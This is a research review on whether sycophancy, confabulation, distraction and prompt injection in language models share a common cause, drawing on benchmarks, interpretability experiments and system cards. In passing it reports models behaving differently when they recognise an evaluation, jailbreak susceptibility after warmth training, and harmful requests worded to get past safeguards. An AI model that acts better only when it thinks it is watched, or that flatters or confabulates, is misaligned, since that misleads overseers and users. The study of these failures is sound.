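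Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found a similar mechanism in other models and tested it on more questions. They looked for directions in a model's internal state that distinguish players, films, cities and songs it knows from ones it doesn't. They counted something as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. One direction responded to "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine", which are altered titles of a real film and song. The directions already existed in base models, so later training probably used them to teach the assistant to decline to answer.

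Adding the "unknown" direction made the assistant version of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, decline nearly every question about unknown subjects. Removing it from the model's weights made refusals much rarer. Adding the "known" direction reduced refusals only slightly overall, though in one case it led the model to give a date of birth for Wilson Brown, a player who does not exist. The effects were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and in Llama 3.1 8B.

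The "unknown" direction has a second effect that supports the common-root claim better: it reduces the attention that fact-retrieving heads give to the subject's name, even when the model has learned facts about that person. An unfamiliar subject would then contribute less to the answer, and the form of the question would count for relatively more. The same signal also makes the model more likely to decline, so it invents an answer about Tavessa only if the refusal fails as well. Perhaps refusal fails more easily when an answer of the right type is readily available, as Lu and colleagues' results suggest. Researchers could check this by gradually strengthening the "unknown" direction across Lu and colleagues' 15 relations. If linear relations needed a stronger signal before the model declined, the form of the question would be competing directly with the "unknown" signal.

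### Questions that make no sense

A question can also be flawed when everything it names is familiar. BullshitBench, a test by Peter Gostev, consists of 100 questions that use real terminology from software, finance, law, medicine and physics but have no sensible answer. A question in this style might be "What torque rating do Saturn's rings need to stay in phase with the planet's day?" A model doesn't need obscure knowledge to notice the problem, so lack of knowledge is a less likely explanation for missing it.

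Three other models grade each response as clear pushback, partial recognition of the problem, or acceptance of the nonsense. Arena, a company that compares AI models, reports rates of clear pushback from 2 to 91 per cent across 88 combinations of model and reasoning setting. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored highest, Qwen 3.5 scored 78 per cent, and GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro each scored 48. Larger models tended to do better, but DeepSeek V3.2, with 685 billion parameters, scored only 13 per cent. Anthropic's models improved from 43 per cent with Claude Opus 4.1 to 91 with Sonnet 4.6, which suggests that training can teach a model to challenge such questions.

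More reasoning often made models worse. Arena suggests this is because reasoning training rewards a model for solving whatever problem it receives, so the model spends the extra effort constructing an answer. This would fit the over-compliance that Gao and colleagues associate with particular neurons, but the benchmark doesn't test the explanation.

Some of the low scores reflect how a model responds more than what it understands. *BullshitBench v2: A Methodology Critique* argues that the test heavily rewards open refusal, and so mixes the ability to detect nonsense with a style of response. In an entry of 7 May 2026 in the benchmark's public repository, petergpt's *BullshitBench v2*, GPT-5.5's chat version clearly rejected 34 of the 100 questions and partly challenged another 39. Its headline score is therefore about a third, though it showed some sign of noticing a problem in almost three-quarters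 of its responses. The grading isn't neutral either, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 is one of the three judges, and the judges agree on only about 80 per cent of outcomes.

The partial challenges are relevant to the common-root claim because the model detected a problem with the question but still went along with it. This looks more like a tendency to supply whatever the question calls for than a failure to recognise the subject.

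### Missing knowledge or misleading wording?

False claims about real subjects make it easier to isolate the effect of framing, because researchers can ask about the same claim in neutral and loaded words. Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, did this with about 13,000 claims on health, science and general knowledge, many of them false. For the false claim that the Great Sphinx of Giza lies east of the Nile, the neutral version asks the model to verify whether it does. Stronger versions tell the model that the claim has come to the user's attention, or that it is "widely accepted" and needs further evidence. The last two request an article or demand a report confirming it.

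With reasoning switched on, the models failed to reject this share of the false claims:

| Model | Neutral question | "Widely accepted" | Demand for a report |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 21% | 37% | 70% |
| Qwen3 8B | 20% | 31% | 45% |
| Qwen3 32B | 21% | 32% | 47% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 21% | 33% | 37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15% | 26% | 39% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16% | 24% | 41% |

The neutral question doesn't suggest that the claim is true, so the first column roughly measures missing or mistaken knowledge. Calling the claim widely accepted raised the failure rate by 8 to 15 percentage points. If every claim a model failed on in the neutral wording also made it fail in the loaded wording, gaps in knowledge account for about 60 to 70 per cent of the failures in the second column, and wording accounts for the rest.

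The third column shows a larger effect but is harder to interpret. A user who demands a report confirming a claim has changed the task, and a model may write the report without accepting the claim, as a person might write one side of a debate. The model should still warn the user that the claim is false, especially on medical questions. Zhu, Chen and colleagues found in *Cancer-Myth* that models frequently leave patients' false presuppositions uncorrected.

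Loaded wording also made models agree more often with true claims. Gemini 2.5 Pro endorsed 80 per cent of them after neutral questions and 91 per cent after demands. The wording pushed answers towards agreement whether or not the claim was true, as F does in the inequality. Some of this shift may be reasonable, since "widely accepted" is weak evidence from an honest user. But false claims gained more agreement than true ones, partly because the models already accepted most of the true ones.

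Reasoning raised overall accuracy by 2 to 11 points, so it helped more here than on BullshitBench. A model can check a false claim about the Sphinx against stored facts, but it has little to look up when a question is nonsensical. But reasoning did not consistently reduce the effect of wording. Without reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy was 38 points lower on demands than on neutral questions, and with reasoning it was 25 points lower. For Qwen3 32B, the gap was 27 points without reasoning and 26 with it.

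Sathyanathan and colleagues read 240 responses in which GPT-OSS 20B or Qwen3 32B supported a false claim, along with the models' reasoning. The models expressed uncertainty in 57 per cent of cases, and in most of those, a small factual error made while gathering support led to a confident wrong conclusion. In 43 per cent of all the cases, the reasoning showed the model selecting favourable evidence, leaving out contrary evidence or misrepresenting facts. About 12 per cent involved fabricated evidence, almost always when the user had asked for an article or report. A lack of knowledge can explain the factual errors, but not why a model leaves out contrary evidence it has already found.

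Tong and colleagues also tried to sort errors by cause, using Llama-3.1-8B's wrong answers on several sets of questions. They tested separately whether the model had the necessary knowledge or skill, and they sampled its answers repeatedly. They gave each error one main label, and the four labels below cover all but a small share of the errors.

| Questions | Missing knowledge | Wrong knowledge | Misleading cue | Unstable answers |
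|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 37% | 48% | 11% | 2% |
| ScientistQA (identify a scientist from clues) | 43% | 5% | 35% | 15% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 21% | 7% | 47% | 20% |
| DROP (questions about a passage) | 24% | 9% | 57% | 10% |

Tong and colleagues warn against comparing the percentages strictly, because the tests of knowledge differed between sets. The labels also describe patterns of answers without establishing their cause. An error is labelled a "misleading cue", roughly, when the model could supply the needed knowledge or skill in a separate test but failed on the full question, which might happen because the full question was harder. Even so, the gap between the sets is wide. On short trivia questions, about 85 per cent of the errors came from missing or wrong knowledge, so framing can explain few of them. Misleading cues seem to matter more when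 a question contains several clues or comes with a passage. A wrong answer to a short factual question is therefore weak evidence for the common-root claim unless the researchers have first checked that the model knows the right answer.

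## Whether the failures rise and fall together, and when context is ignored

Most of the experiments so far examined one failure at a time, with different models and questions for each. To check whether the failures vary together across models, researchers need to test several failures on the same models and control for general ability. The best available comparisons cover two or three of the failures and rarely control for ability.

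### Deference to users and to better sources

Shapira and colleagues measured how often models adopted a position when the user endorsed it and when a textbook, an expert or a tool did. On half of the questions, the model had been right and the endorsement backed a wrong option. On the other half, the model had been wrong and the endorsement backed the right option, so switching to it improved the answer.

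Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's position much less often than Claude Sonnet 5 (21 per cent of the time against 78), which makes it look far less sycophantic, but it also adopted the credible source's position much less often (27 per cent against 98). Corrections made up half of the questions, so Opus 5 accepted at most 54 per cent of the credible sources' corrections, and reached that figure only if it rejected all their wrong suggestions. Sonnet 5 must have accepted at least 96 per cent of those wrong suggestions. A model that weighed support well would respond very differently to a bare opinion and a textbook, but Opus 5's two rates differ by only 6 points.

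The other models fitted the same pattern, but there were only four commercial models and two small open ones. With four points, a correlation has to exceed 0.95 to pass the usual 5 per cent test of statistical significance. Shapira and colleagues also point out that the pattern could arise because a model that is surer of its first answer is less likely to change it, whoever is speaking.

They held that difference fixed by comparing each model with itself, with and without measures meant to reduce sycophancy. Deference to the user and to the credible source fell together, with a correlation of 0.87 in the commercial models and 0.90 in the open ones. The added instructions mentioned only the user, so a model that followed them exactly would have kept deferring to textbooks. This makes it more likely that the two kinds of deference are really linked, unless the instructions worked by making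 the models more confident in their original answers.

The comparison links sycophancy to a useful ability but not to the other three failures, because every prompt contained a claim about the answer and both rates measure how readily a model follows such claims. An irrelevant passage, a planted command and a question about the invented moon Tavessa contain no such claim for Opus 5 to reject. If Opus 5 resists these claims because it is overconfident, it might even confabulate more.

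### The same models under different baits

*StabilityBench* (Kondrup, Yang and colleagues, 2026) offers a closer test, measuring both sycophancy and distraction in the same ten models (nine by the abstract's count) from OpenAI, Google and Mistral. It added four kinds of "bait" to existing questions. Three tested for sycophancy: the user proposed a wrong answer, stated something false before asking the question, or asked "Are you sure?" after the model had replied. The fourth tested for distraction with a remark on the same topic that gave no clue to the answer. For example, before a problem about coins, the user mentioned that a certain method often fails with some sets of coins.

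All four baits turned more than 15 per cent of a model's correct answers into wrong ones in at least some tests, and this happened in every model family. So models vulnerable to one kind of bait are generally vulnerable to the others too.

But the most damaging bait changed with the subject. On medical questions it was the distracting remark, which spoiled 27.2 per cent of good answers. On harmful requests, which a model should refuse, only the wrong answer and the false statement spoiled more than 10 per cent of good answers. On mathematics all four baits did a lot of harm. A single susceptibility to context doesn't explain these differences. The tasks might, since a stray remark about a topic is unlikely to make a model grant a harmful request.

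These rates probably overstate the harm. The models ran with some randomness, so a model could answer a question correctly once and wrongly the next time without any bait. The measure starts from correct answers, so it counts every such random error as damage, and averaging over five runs doesn't remove the bias. The competition mathematics test has only 15 problems. For the harmful requests, a judging model agreed that the task was unchanged in only 35 per cent of cases, which Kondrup and colleagues attribute partly to the judging model refusing to evaluate them.

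Testing the common-root claim also requires checking whether the models most affected by sycophantic baits are the ones most affected by distraction. Kondrup and colleagues chart each model's rates without reporting that correlation, but they have released their results, so other researchers could calculate it. With ten models, the correlation would have to exceed about 0.63 to be statistically significant. The analysis would also have to control for ability, because the more capable models generally scored higher with and without baits. Mistral's largest model was an exception and was less stable than the smaller ones.

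### Correlations without a common root

*The Granularity Gap* (Keough, 2026) reports correlations between failures. The study gave 350 prompts to eight versions of Google's Gemini. The prompts included false claims, pleas for praise and requests for help with something unethical. One of the eight versions, Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview, was also the main judge, scoring the 8,830 responses from 1 to 5 for sycophancy, untruthfulness and compliance with harmful requests. Sycophancy correlated with untruthfulness at 0.40 and with compliance at 0.36, while untruthfulness and compliance correlated at 0.32.

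These figures compare individual responses rather than models. A prompt that combines a false claim with a plea for support might lead any model to flatter the user and say something false, which would produce a correlation even if all eight models were identical. Keough also pooled responses given with and without an instruction to challenge false premises. That instruction cut the average sycophancy score from 2.21 to 1.16 and could easily have also made the responses more truthful. None of the three scores measures distraction or obedience to commands planted in a document.

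The grading method could also explain some of the correlation. One judge gave all three scores at once, so a bad impression of a response could have raised all of them (higher scores are worse). The scales also overlap, because the worst truthfulness score covers responses that agree with the user's errors, which is also sycophantic. In addition, 94 per cent of responses received the best possible truthfulness score, so the correlations involving truthfulness depend heavily on the other 6 per cent. Keough therefore treats the result as two judgements that occur together in one evaluator, not as an independently verified effect on factual accuracy.

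A simple calculation shows how large a misleading correlation can be. Suppose that sycophancy and distraction have nothing in common except that both become rarer as general ability rises, and that each has a correlation of −0.7 with ability. They will then have a correlation of (−0.7) × (−0.7) = 0.49 with each other. Assuming the relationships are roughly linear, researchers can remove the effect of ability with a standard formula:

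correlation at equal ability = (r₁₂ − r₁ₐ × r₂ₐ) ÷ √[(1 − r₁ₐ²)(1 − r₂ₐ²)]

Here r₁₂ is the correlation between the two failures, and r₁ₐ and r₂ₐ are their correlations with ability. In the example, the numerator is 0.49 − 0.49, so the correlation is zero after controlling for ability. A shared grader can create a correlation in the same way. If the grader's overall impression of a response correlates at 0.6 with each of two otherwise unrelated scores, those scores will correlate at 0.36 with each other, which is about what Keough found.

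Ability seems to matter for sycophancy. In *Benchmarking and Mitigating Sycophancy in Medical Vision Language Models*, Xu, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested 16 models that answer questions about medical images. After a model answered correctly, they asked again with added pressure, such as an expert's disagreement or an emotional appeal. Commercial models changed 43.6 per cent of their correct answers on average, general open models 53.3 per cent, and medical specialist models 70.5 per cent. These rates are high partly because Xu and colleagues selected questions on which pressure had already changed some model's answer.

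Xu and colleagues conclude that accuracy does not protect models against pressure. Yet the commercial models were more accurate and less sycophantic, while the medical models tended to be worse on both counts. The weaker models may have been less sure of their answers. If weaker models are also easier to distract, sycophancy and distraction would correlate across these 16 models whether or not they share a cause.

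Some evidence also suggests that sensitivity to a prompt is not a single trait. In *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025) had 15 models fill in a moral questionnaire while playing 100 different characters. They measured how much each model's answers varied when it played the same character repeatedly, and how much its answers changed between characters. The correlation between steadiness and responsiveness to the character was −0.03, so models that answered more consistently were generally no harder to influence by changing the character.

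The instructions asked the models to change their answers to suit a character, so this responsiveness isn't a failure. The models also differed little in responsiveness (the most responsive was 1.6 times as responsive as the least, compared with a 33-fold range in steadiness), which makes a correlation hard to detect. Still, the result suggests that researchers should distinguish the unsteadiness caused by gibberish from the influence of a user's guess.

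### Training a model to be warmer

Changing one model and comparing it with its original version avoids many of these problems. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, did this with five models, from a Llama with 8 billion parameters to GPT-4o. They took real chatbot conversations and had a model rewrite the replies with more empathy and validation while trying to keep the content the same. They then trained the five models on the rewritten replies and tested them with questions on medicine, trivia, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

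The warm models made more mistakes than the originals even on plain questions. Adding a sentence to the question changed the size of the gap:

| Added to the question | Extra errors in the warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| What is at stake for the user | 7.4 |
| Admiration for the model, or deference to it | 5.2 |
| An emotion (sadness, anger or happiness) | 8.9 |
| Sadness alone | 11.9 |
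| A wrong belief | 11 |
| A wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The estimates come from several statistical models, so small differences between rows mean little. But one change in training clearly affected both factual accuracy and deference to false beliefs. Further training alone doesn't explain the damage. The researchers also trained three of the language models on cold, direct replies, and the changes in their error rates ranged from a 13-point fall to a 3-point rise. A general loss of ability doesn't explain it either, because the warm models did about as well as the originals on broad tests of knowledge and school mathematics, except for the smallest Llama, which lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test.

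The common-root claim predicts this kind of result, at least for two sorts of error. It is less clear that the extra mistakes on plain questions were confabulations. The increase was smallest on trivia (4.9 points), where a model usually has to recall a fact or invent one, and larger on medicine (8.6) and common misconceptions (8.4). A warm model might repeat a popular myth because its training favoured replies that avoid contradiction. Most of the 11-point gap also depends little on the user's stated belief, since the warm models' error rate was already about 7 points higher without one.

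The table also contains some evidence about distraction. A user's sadness has no bearing on whether the Earth is flat, so a sentence about it is a distractor. If warmth training had weakened the models' ability to set irrelevant text aside, any irrelevant sentence should have widened the gap. A sentence about the stakes did not widen it, and one expressing admiration for the model narrowed it. The effect depended on the emotional content, which fits a habit of accommodating the speaker better than a general tendency to be swayed by context.

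It is unclear whether warmth also makes a model more obedient. Ibrahim and colleagues found that warm and original models refused harmful requests at similar rates. But *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (Cheung and Yang, 2026) reports that warmth training makes models easier to jailbreak, or trick into producing harmful material. Cheung and Yang ask whether this comes from warmth itself or from how researchers build the training data, and they try pairing disagreeable users with warm, calming replies. If a model can learn warmth from such examples without becoming easier to mislead, the training data, rather than a shared mechanism, may link warmth to these failures. Either way, jailbreaks come from the user, so these results are weak evidence about commands planted in documents.

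### Successive models from one laboratory

Developers publish a system card with each major model, describing its abilities and safety test results. Anthropic released several in 2026, so readers can roughly check whether sycophancy, hallucination and susceptibility to prompt injection declined together.

Anthropic's April *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports much higher scores on many tests of ability. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an outside summary of the card, the model scored 80 per cent for handling false premises honestly, up from 76 for the best earlier Claude model. Earlier models had often invented the output of a tool they lacked, and the score for admitting that the tool was missing rose from 61.8 to 84.8 per cent. Honesty under pressure stayed at 95.4 per cent, where there was little room to improve. So even closely related measures changed by very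 different amounts.

In June, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 hallucinated much less than Sonnet 4.6 and was also much less sycophantic, as we would expect if the two failures shared a root. The model was slightly more susceptible to harmful system prompts, but those are not injections because they come from whoever sets up the assistant. Yet Sonnet 5 adopted 78 per cent of users' positions in Shapira and colleagues' experiment. It may be less deferential than its predecessor but still very deferential, or the two assessments may measure different behaviour.

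Claude Mythos 5, which appeared the same month, fits the prediction less well. Anthropic reported the best result so far on an injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, while the model's general behaviour was about level with that of Claude Opus 4.8. Digital Applied (2026), in a commercial summary of the model's system card, gives a success rate of 0.41 per cent for injection attacks on coding tasks, down from 2.09 per cent for Opus 4.8. A commenter in the Hacker News thread *System Card* interpreted the same card as showing a higher rate of hallucination than Opus. A forum comment is weak evidence, but if it is right, hallucination increased while the success rate of injection attacks fell.

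The September card for Mythos 5.1 also reported mixed results. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on LessWrong, notes that resistance to prompt injection improved again. But Anthropic found that the model gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models did.

None of this is strong evidence for or against a common root. The cards compare models against different predecessors and don't use one fixed set of tests. Developers also target particular failures directly, so training against injection could lower that rate alone even if the failures shared a root, and separate fixes could lower every rate at once even if they didn't.

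The trends are even harder to interpret for the newest models, which Anthropic announced in November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). According to the system card, internal evidence suggested that Mythos 5.2 had treated the situation as a test and acted on that in 43 per cent of the transcripts from Anthropic's behavioural audit, compared with 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 per cent for Opus 5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) highlights this result and points out that Anthropic gives little indication of how the awareness changes the model's behaviour. If models behave better when they recognise a test, every failure could appear to decline together without any change in ordinary use.

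### When a model ignores its context

In some errors, the model pays too little attention to its context, which seems to contradict the common-root claim. Suppose a user asks, "Leaving Jupiter aside, which planet has the shortest day?" The answer is Saturn, and a model that says "Jupiter" has answered the familiar question instead of the user's. Chatbots have made this kind of mistake with well-known puzzles. In one, a surgeon says of an injured boy, "He's my son," and the solution is that the surgeon is his mother. Some models have still answered "his mother" when the puzzle was changed to state that the surgeon is the boy's father.

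A model can also reject a correct document because it conflicts with stored knowledge. Opus 5 did something similar when it rejected at least 46 per cent of the corrections that prompts attributed to credible sources. Those prompts gave only the source's answer, so a document that explained the answer might have been more persuasive. Larger models may be more prone to this error, since they relied more on stored knowledge in Fouilhé and colleagues' experiments.

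These cases refute the idea that models simply give context too much weight. They are less of a problem for a claim about framing and the queried subject, because both can be in the context. "Leaving Jupiter aside" is part of what the user is asking, while the rest of the sentence closely resembles a question whose usual answer is Jupiter. In the inequality, the familiar wording adds to Jupiter's score and the exception subtracts too little. The model that named Yann LeCun when asked for female AI scientists made a similar mistake. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, the medical image and the social pressure were both in the context, and the model often gave in to the pressure. Reducing the influence of the whole context would have weakened the influence of the image too.

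More broadly, models might follow whatever their input resembles on the surface. An altered riddle resembles the original, an irrelevant clause resembles a step in a calculation, and a planted command can resemble a message from the user. This would connect altered puzzles with the task-like distractors that hurt performance so much in NoisyBench. It doesn't explain why Opus 5 rejects a textbook's correction, which looks more like overconfidence in its own answer.

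Almost any error resembles something, so the claim is testable only if researchers choose a measure of resemblance before they see the model's answers. They could count how often each puzzle appears in training text, then alter famous and obscure puzzles of equal difficulty. If the claim is right, models should fail more often on the altered famous puzzles. Changing the names and setting should reduce those failures, because the altered version would look less like the original.

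Comparing models could also separate the broader claim from the idea that a single setting controls how much weight a model gives to context. If models differ mainly in that weight, those that defer least to users should do worst on altered puzzles, because they hold on to stored answers. If they differ mainly in how easily surface resemblance misleads them, those that fail on altered puzzles should also be the easiest to distract with task-like text. Researchers could find out which pattern holds by giving the same models false hints, task-like distractors and altered puzzles, then comparing models of similar ability.

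## Interventions on the inside of models

Comparing models can show that two failures tend to occur together, but not that the same parts of a model produce them. To test the strongest version of the common-root claim, researchers have to alter a part that matters for one failure and see whether the others change too.

### Signals and causes

A part of a model can carry information about a behaviour without producing it. Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, found an example in two small open models, Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B. They asked the models questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and challenged each answer with "I don't think that's right, are you sure?" They then trained linear probes to distinguish cases where the model gave up a correct answer from those where it kept one. Probes on Gemma's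 residual stream (the running total to which every layer adds its output) were up to 99.6 per cent accurate, and probes on its MLP layers up to 97.3 per cent.

Each probe defines a direction in the model's internal state, running from "keeps its answer" to "gives in". The researchers shifted the state the opposite way while the model ran. If the probes had found the cause, every such shift should have helped. The table shows how often the models were right after the challenge:

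| What the researchers shifted | Gemma-3-4B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 42.6% | 37.2% |
| Attention heads, along the probe's direction | 53.6% | 49.3% |
| Attention heads, in a random direction | 42.7% | 39.0% |
| Residual stream, along the probe's direction | 46.9% | 39.0% |
| MLP layers, along the probe's direction | 39.6% | 39.8% |
| MLP layers, in a random direction | 45.1% | 42.0% |

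Only the shift to the attention heads clearly helped in both models. In the MLP layers, the direction from a highly accurate probe did no better than a random direction.

The most influential heads also gave unusually high attention weights to the user's expression of doubt. This does not show that attention to the doubt makes the model give in, because Genadi and colleagues altered what these heads output and not where they attended. In Qu and Gomes's work on maths problems, some heads that drew on the same irrelevant clause pushed the model towards the error, and others pushed it away. Showing that attention to added text causes compliance would require changing the attention weights themselves.

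Interventions can mislead too. Besides checking the model's general ability, researchers need to compare each change with a random one of similar size, because almost any large change will alter a model's behaviour. Even if an intervention produces a behaviour, the model may normally produce that behaviour through a different mechanism.

### A dial for context against stored knowledge

The simplest shared mechanism would be a single internal control over how much a model relies on its context. In *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, Minder, Du and colleagues (2024) looked for one. They gave models a false statement, such as "Paris is in England", asked where Paris is, and told them either to use the statement or to ignore it. A model passed only if it answered "England" when told to use the statement and "France" when told to ignore it. After fine-tuning, versions of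 Llama-3.1, Mistral and Gemma-2 with 7 to 9 billion parameters passed 85 to 95 per cent of the time.

To find where Llama represented the instruction, the researchers used activation patching. They ran the model on two prompts that differed only in that instruction, then copied the output of some attention layers from one run into the other. Copying the attention output of layers 12 to 16 at the last position was enough to switch the answer. The answer taken from the false statement became likely in the model's internal state only after about layer 24, so the earlier layers seem to determine which source to use and the later ones seem to retrieve the answer from it.

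The researchers then searched layer 16 for a single direction, u, that could switch the answer by itself. If h is the model's internal state at that layer, the intervention is

new h = h − (u · h)u + cu

The second term removes the state's existing component along u, and the third replaces it with a chosen value, c. Llama should then answer from its context when c is 6 and from stored knowledge when c is −6, even though the prompt no longer specifies which to use.

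Using this direction worked for 83 per cent of the pairs in the fine-tuned Llama, compared with 95 per cent for written instructions. The same direction worked for 73 per cent in the ordinary Llama assistant, which had no training on this task and did much worse with written instructions. It worked well in the base model when the prompt included ten worked examples, but not at all without them. Gemma-2 and Mistral each had their own direction that could be used in the same way.

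One result suggests that the model normally uses u, even though the researchers trained u to switch answers and could have created something artificial. The versions of Llama that followed the written instructions best also showed the largest difference along u between the two instructions, with a correlation of 0.91.

This direction is the best candidate for the single dial in the fifth prediction, but Minder and colleagues tested it on conflicts between a statement and a stored fact, not on the four failures themselves. Some of those failures, such as the planted command in the CV and the question about Tavessa, involve no such conflict. The dial also works the same way whether or not the context is right, so a model set to −6 would presumably ignore the news that Spain had won the World Cup as readily as a false claim about Paris. The dial worked best when the model could copy the answer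 from the context and less well when it had to reason from it.

A useful next experiment would be to set the dial to −6 in the planet example and measure the loss of influence for each of the user's guess, the passage on Saturn's rings and the planted command. If only the guess lost influence, the dial would control belief in claims rather than susceptibility to framing in general.

### Deleting weights that support sycophancy

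Shapira and colleagues started from one failure and checked what else depended on the same parts of the model. Using only examples of sycophancy, they chose 1,000 weights (the individual numbers set during training) to remove from Llama-3.1-8B and another 1,000 from Qwen2.5-7B.

For each model, one set contained 512 multiple-choice conversations in which the model gave up a correct answer because the user backed a wrong option or doubted the right one. A second set contained 512 examples of behaviour worth preserving, half of them general instructions and half factual questions with no claim attached. Neither set included a claim from a textbook, an expert or a tool.

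Testing the removal of billions of weights one at a time would take far too long, so the researchers estimated the effect. Let ℓ be the loss on a response, which is higher when the model considers the response less likely. The slope ∂ℓ/∂w gives the rate at which the loss changes as the weight w changes. Setting w to zero changes it by −w, which gives

predicted change in loss ≈ −w × ∂ℓ/∂w

If a weight is 0.02 and the slope is −5, removing the weight should raise the loss by about 0.1, making the sycophantic response less likely. The researchers scored each weight for removal by averaging this change over the sycophantic examples. For the behaviour they wanted to preserve, they averaged the absolute size of the change, since a large change in either direction would be unwelcome. They protected the weights that mattered most for that behaviour, then set the 1,000 highest-scoring weights among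 the rest to zero, about one in ten million of the weights they could have chosen.

The estimate ignores interactions between weights, so it may have missed some that matter only in combination. But it served only to choose the weights, and the researchers measured the effects after actually deleting them. The table gives the percentage of correct answers that each kind of pressure overturned:

| Pressure from the user | Llama, original | Llama, pruned | Qwen, original | Qwen, pruned |
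|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wordings used to choose the weights | 57.4 | 37.5 | 51.3 | 29.4 |
| A wish that an option were right | 57.7 | 38.7 | 73.6 | 36.0 |
| Insisting on another answer afterwards | 84.7 | 48.6 | 38.1 | 14.8 |
| An argument with no content | 89.7 | 55.4 | 72.1 | 45.5 |

Sycophancy fell by roughly a third to three-fifths in these tests. Deleting 1,000 random weights of similar size from the same parts of the model changed the rates by no more than half a point. Deleting weights chosen using statements of belief and doubt also weakened deference to wishes, about as much as deference to beliefs in Llama and more in Qwen. The two tendencies therefore seem to rely on some of the same weights, although deference to wishes had suggested a separate tendency to accommodate the user.

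The models mostly kept their general abilities. Llama's scores on tests of knowledge, reading and coding stayed within about 3 points of the originals. Qwen lost 3.6 points on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, and 3.7 on one of two coding tests, where random deletions had almost no effect. Both models answered questions about a passage roughly as well as before. They could still learn from examples in the prompt that "foo" meant a positive film review and "bar" a negative one. The deletions therefore did not simply make the models worse at using their context.

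They did make the models less responsive to claims from better sources. The next table shows how far each claim moved the log-odds in the direction it pointed:

| Claim | Llama, original | Llama, pruned | Qwen, original | Qwen, pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User asserts a wrong answer | 5.6 | 3.6 | 16.4 | 9.4 |
| Reliable source asserts a wrong answer | 6.5 | 3.9 | 25.0 | 15.9 |
| Reliable source asserts the right answer | 6.1 | 2.9 | 24.9 | 18.7 |

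The third row covers questions the model first got wrong, where a selective fix would have left the effect of sound corrections unchanged. In Llama, sound corrections lost 53 per cent of their effect, while the user's false claims lost only 35 per cent. Qwen did better, with sound corrections losing 25 per cent and false claims 42 per cent. The difference suggests that how much the fix reduces useful updating depends on the model.

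Shapira and colleagues then repeated the selection with claims from reliable sources instead of from users. If the two behaviours used unrelated weights, two sets of 1,000 drawn from billions should have shared almost none.

| Two selections compared | Llama, weights in common | Qwen, weights in common |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy, repeated with new examples | 84.7% | 69.9% |
| Sycophancy and reliable sources | 38.8% | 30.2% |
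| Sycophancy and recall of trivia | 1.0% | 0.7% |

The method does not select exactly the same weights each time, even for the same behaviour, so the overlap in the first row is the practical maximum. The overlap between sycophancy and updating from reliable sources is a little under half of that maximum. The two behaviours share a substantial part of the weights that support them, though each also seems to depend on weights that the other does not.

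The trivia comparison shows that these weights don't simply store or retrieve facts. It is weaker evidence against the possibility that some of the shared weights respond to any mention of an answer option, endorsed or not. Claims from users and from reliable sources both named an option, whereas the trivia questions had no options and no claims, and Yao and colleagues found that a bare mention also shifts small models' answers. Repeating the selection with sentences such as "One of the listed options is B" would show how much of the overlap comes from naming an option.

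The link did not extend to other behaviour that people call sycophancy. An average measure of overly positive feedback on users' work rose from 49.4 to 49.9 per cent in Llama and from 42.2 to 47.9 in Qwen. An average of three measures of how far the models accommodated users in open-ended conversations fell by 1 point in Llama and 1.6 in Qwen. Reversals of moral judgments under pressure fell from 33 to 28 per cent in Llama and from 54 to 52 in Qwen. None of these changes was comparable to the large effect on factual sycophancy, but the tests could easily have missed a weak link. Random deletions raised Llama's score for positive feedback by 5 points, and most of the scores for open-ended conversations were above 90 per cent to begin with.

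The researchers linked factual sycophancy to a useful ability in two small models. The main limitation for the common-root claim is that they did not test whether the deletions changed distraction, prompt injection or confabulation.

### Neurons that predict invented answers

Confabulation was the starting point for Gao and colleagues, who studied six open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. They asked each model trivia questions ten times over. For each model, they kept 1,000 questions that it always got right and 1,000 to which it always gave a wrong answer instead of declining. They then looked at the neurons, the individual units inside the MLP layers, at the moment when the model produced the words of its answer, and calculated for each one

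contribution = size of the neuron's output ÷ size of the layer's total output

The researchers trained a classifier to predict from these contributions whether an answer was wrong, with a penalty that forced it to rely on few neurons. They called the neurons whose activity predicted a wrong answer H-neurons. These made up between 1 and 35 of every 100,000 neurons, depending on the model.

On new trivia questions, classifiers using these neurons were right 70 to 84 per cent of the time, compared with 56 to 68 per cent for the same number of random neurons. They also recognised invented answers about things that do not exist 72 to 97 per cent of the time in five of the models, but only 43 per cent of the time in Llama-3.1-8B, which was worse than with random neurons. The results from the five models suggest that confident errors about real subjects have something in common with those about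 nonexistent ones, such as the moon Tavessa.

To see what the neurons do, Gao and colleagues multiplied their activity by a factor between 0 (switched off) and 3 (tripled) and gave the models four tests:

- **False premises:** questions that assume something untrue, such as that cats have feathers.
- **Misleading context:** a passage of fabricated information, followed by questions about it.
- **Sycophancy:** a correct answer, followed by "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?"
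- **Harmful requests:** 390 forbidden questions in wording designed to get round a model's safeguards.

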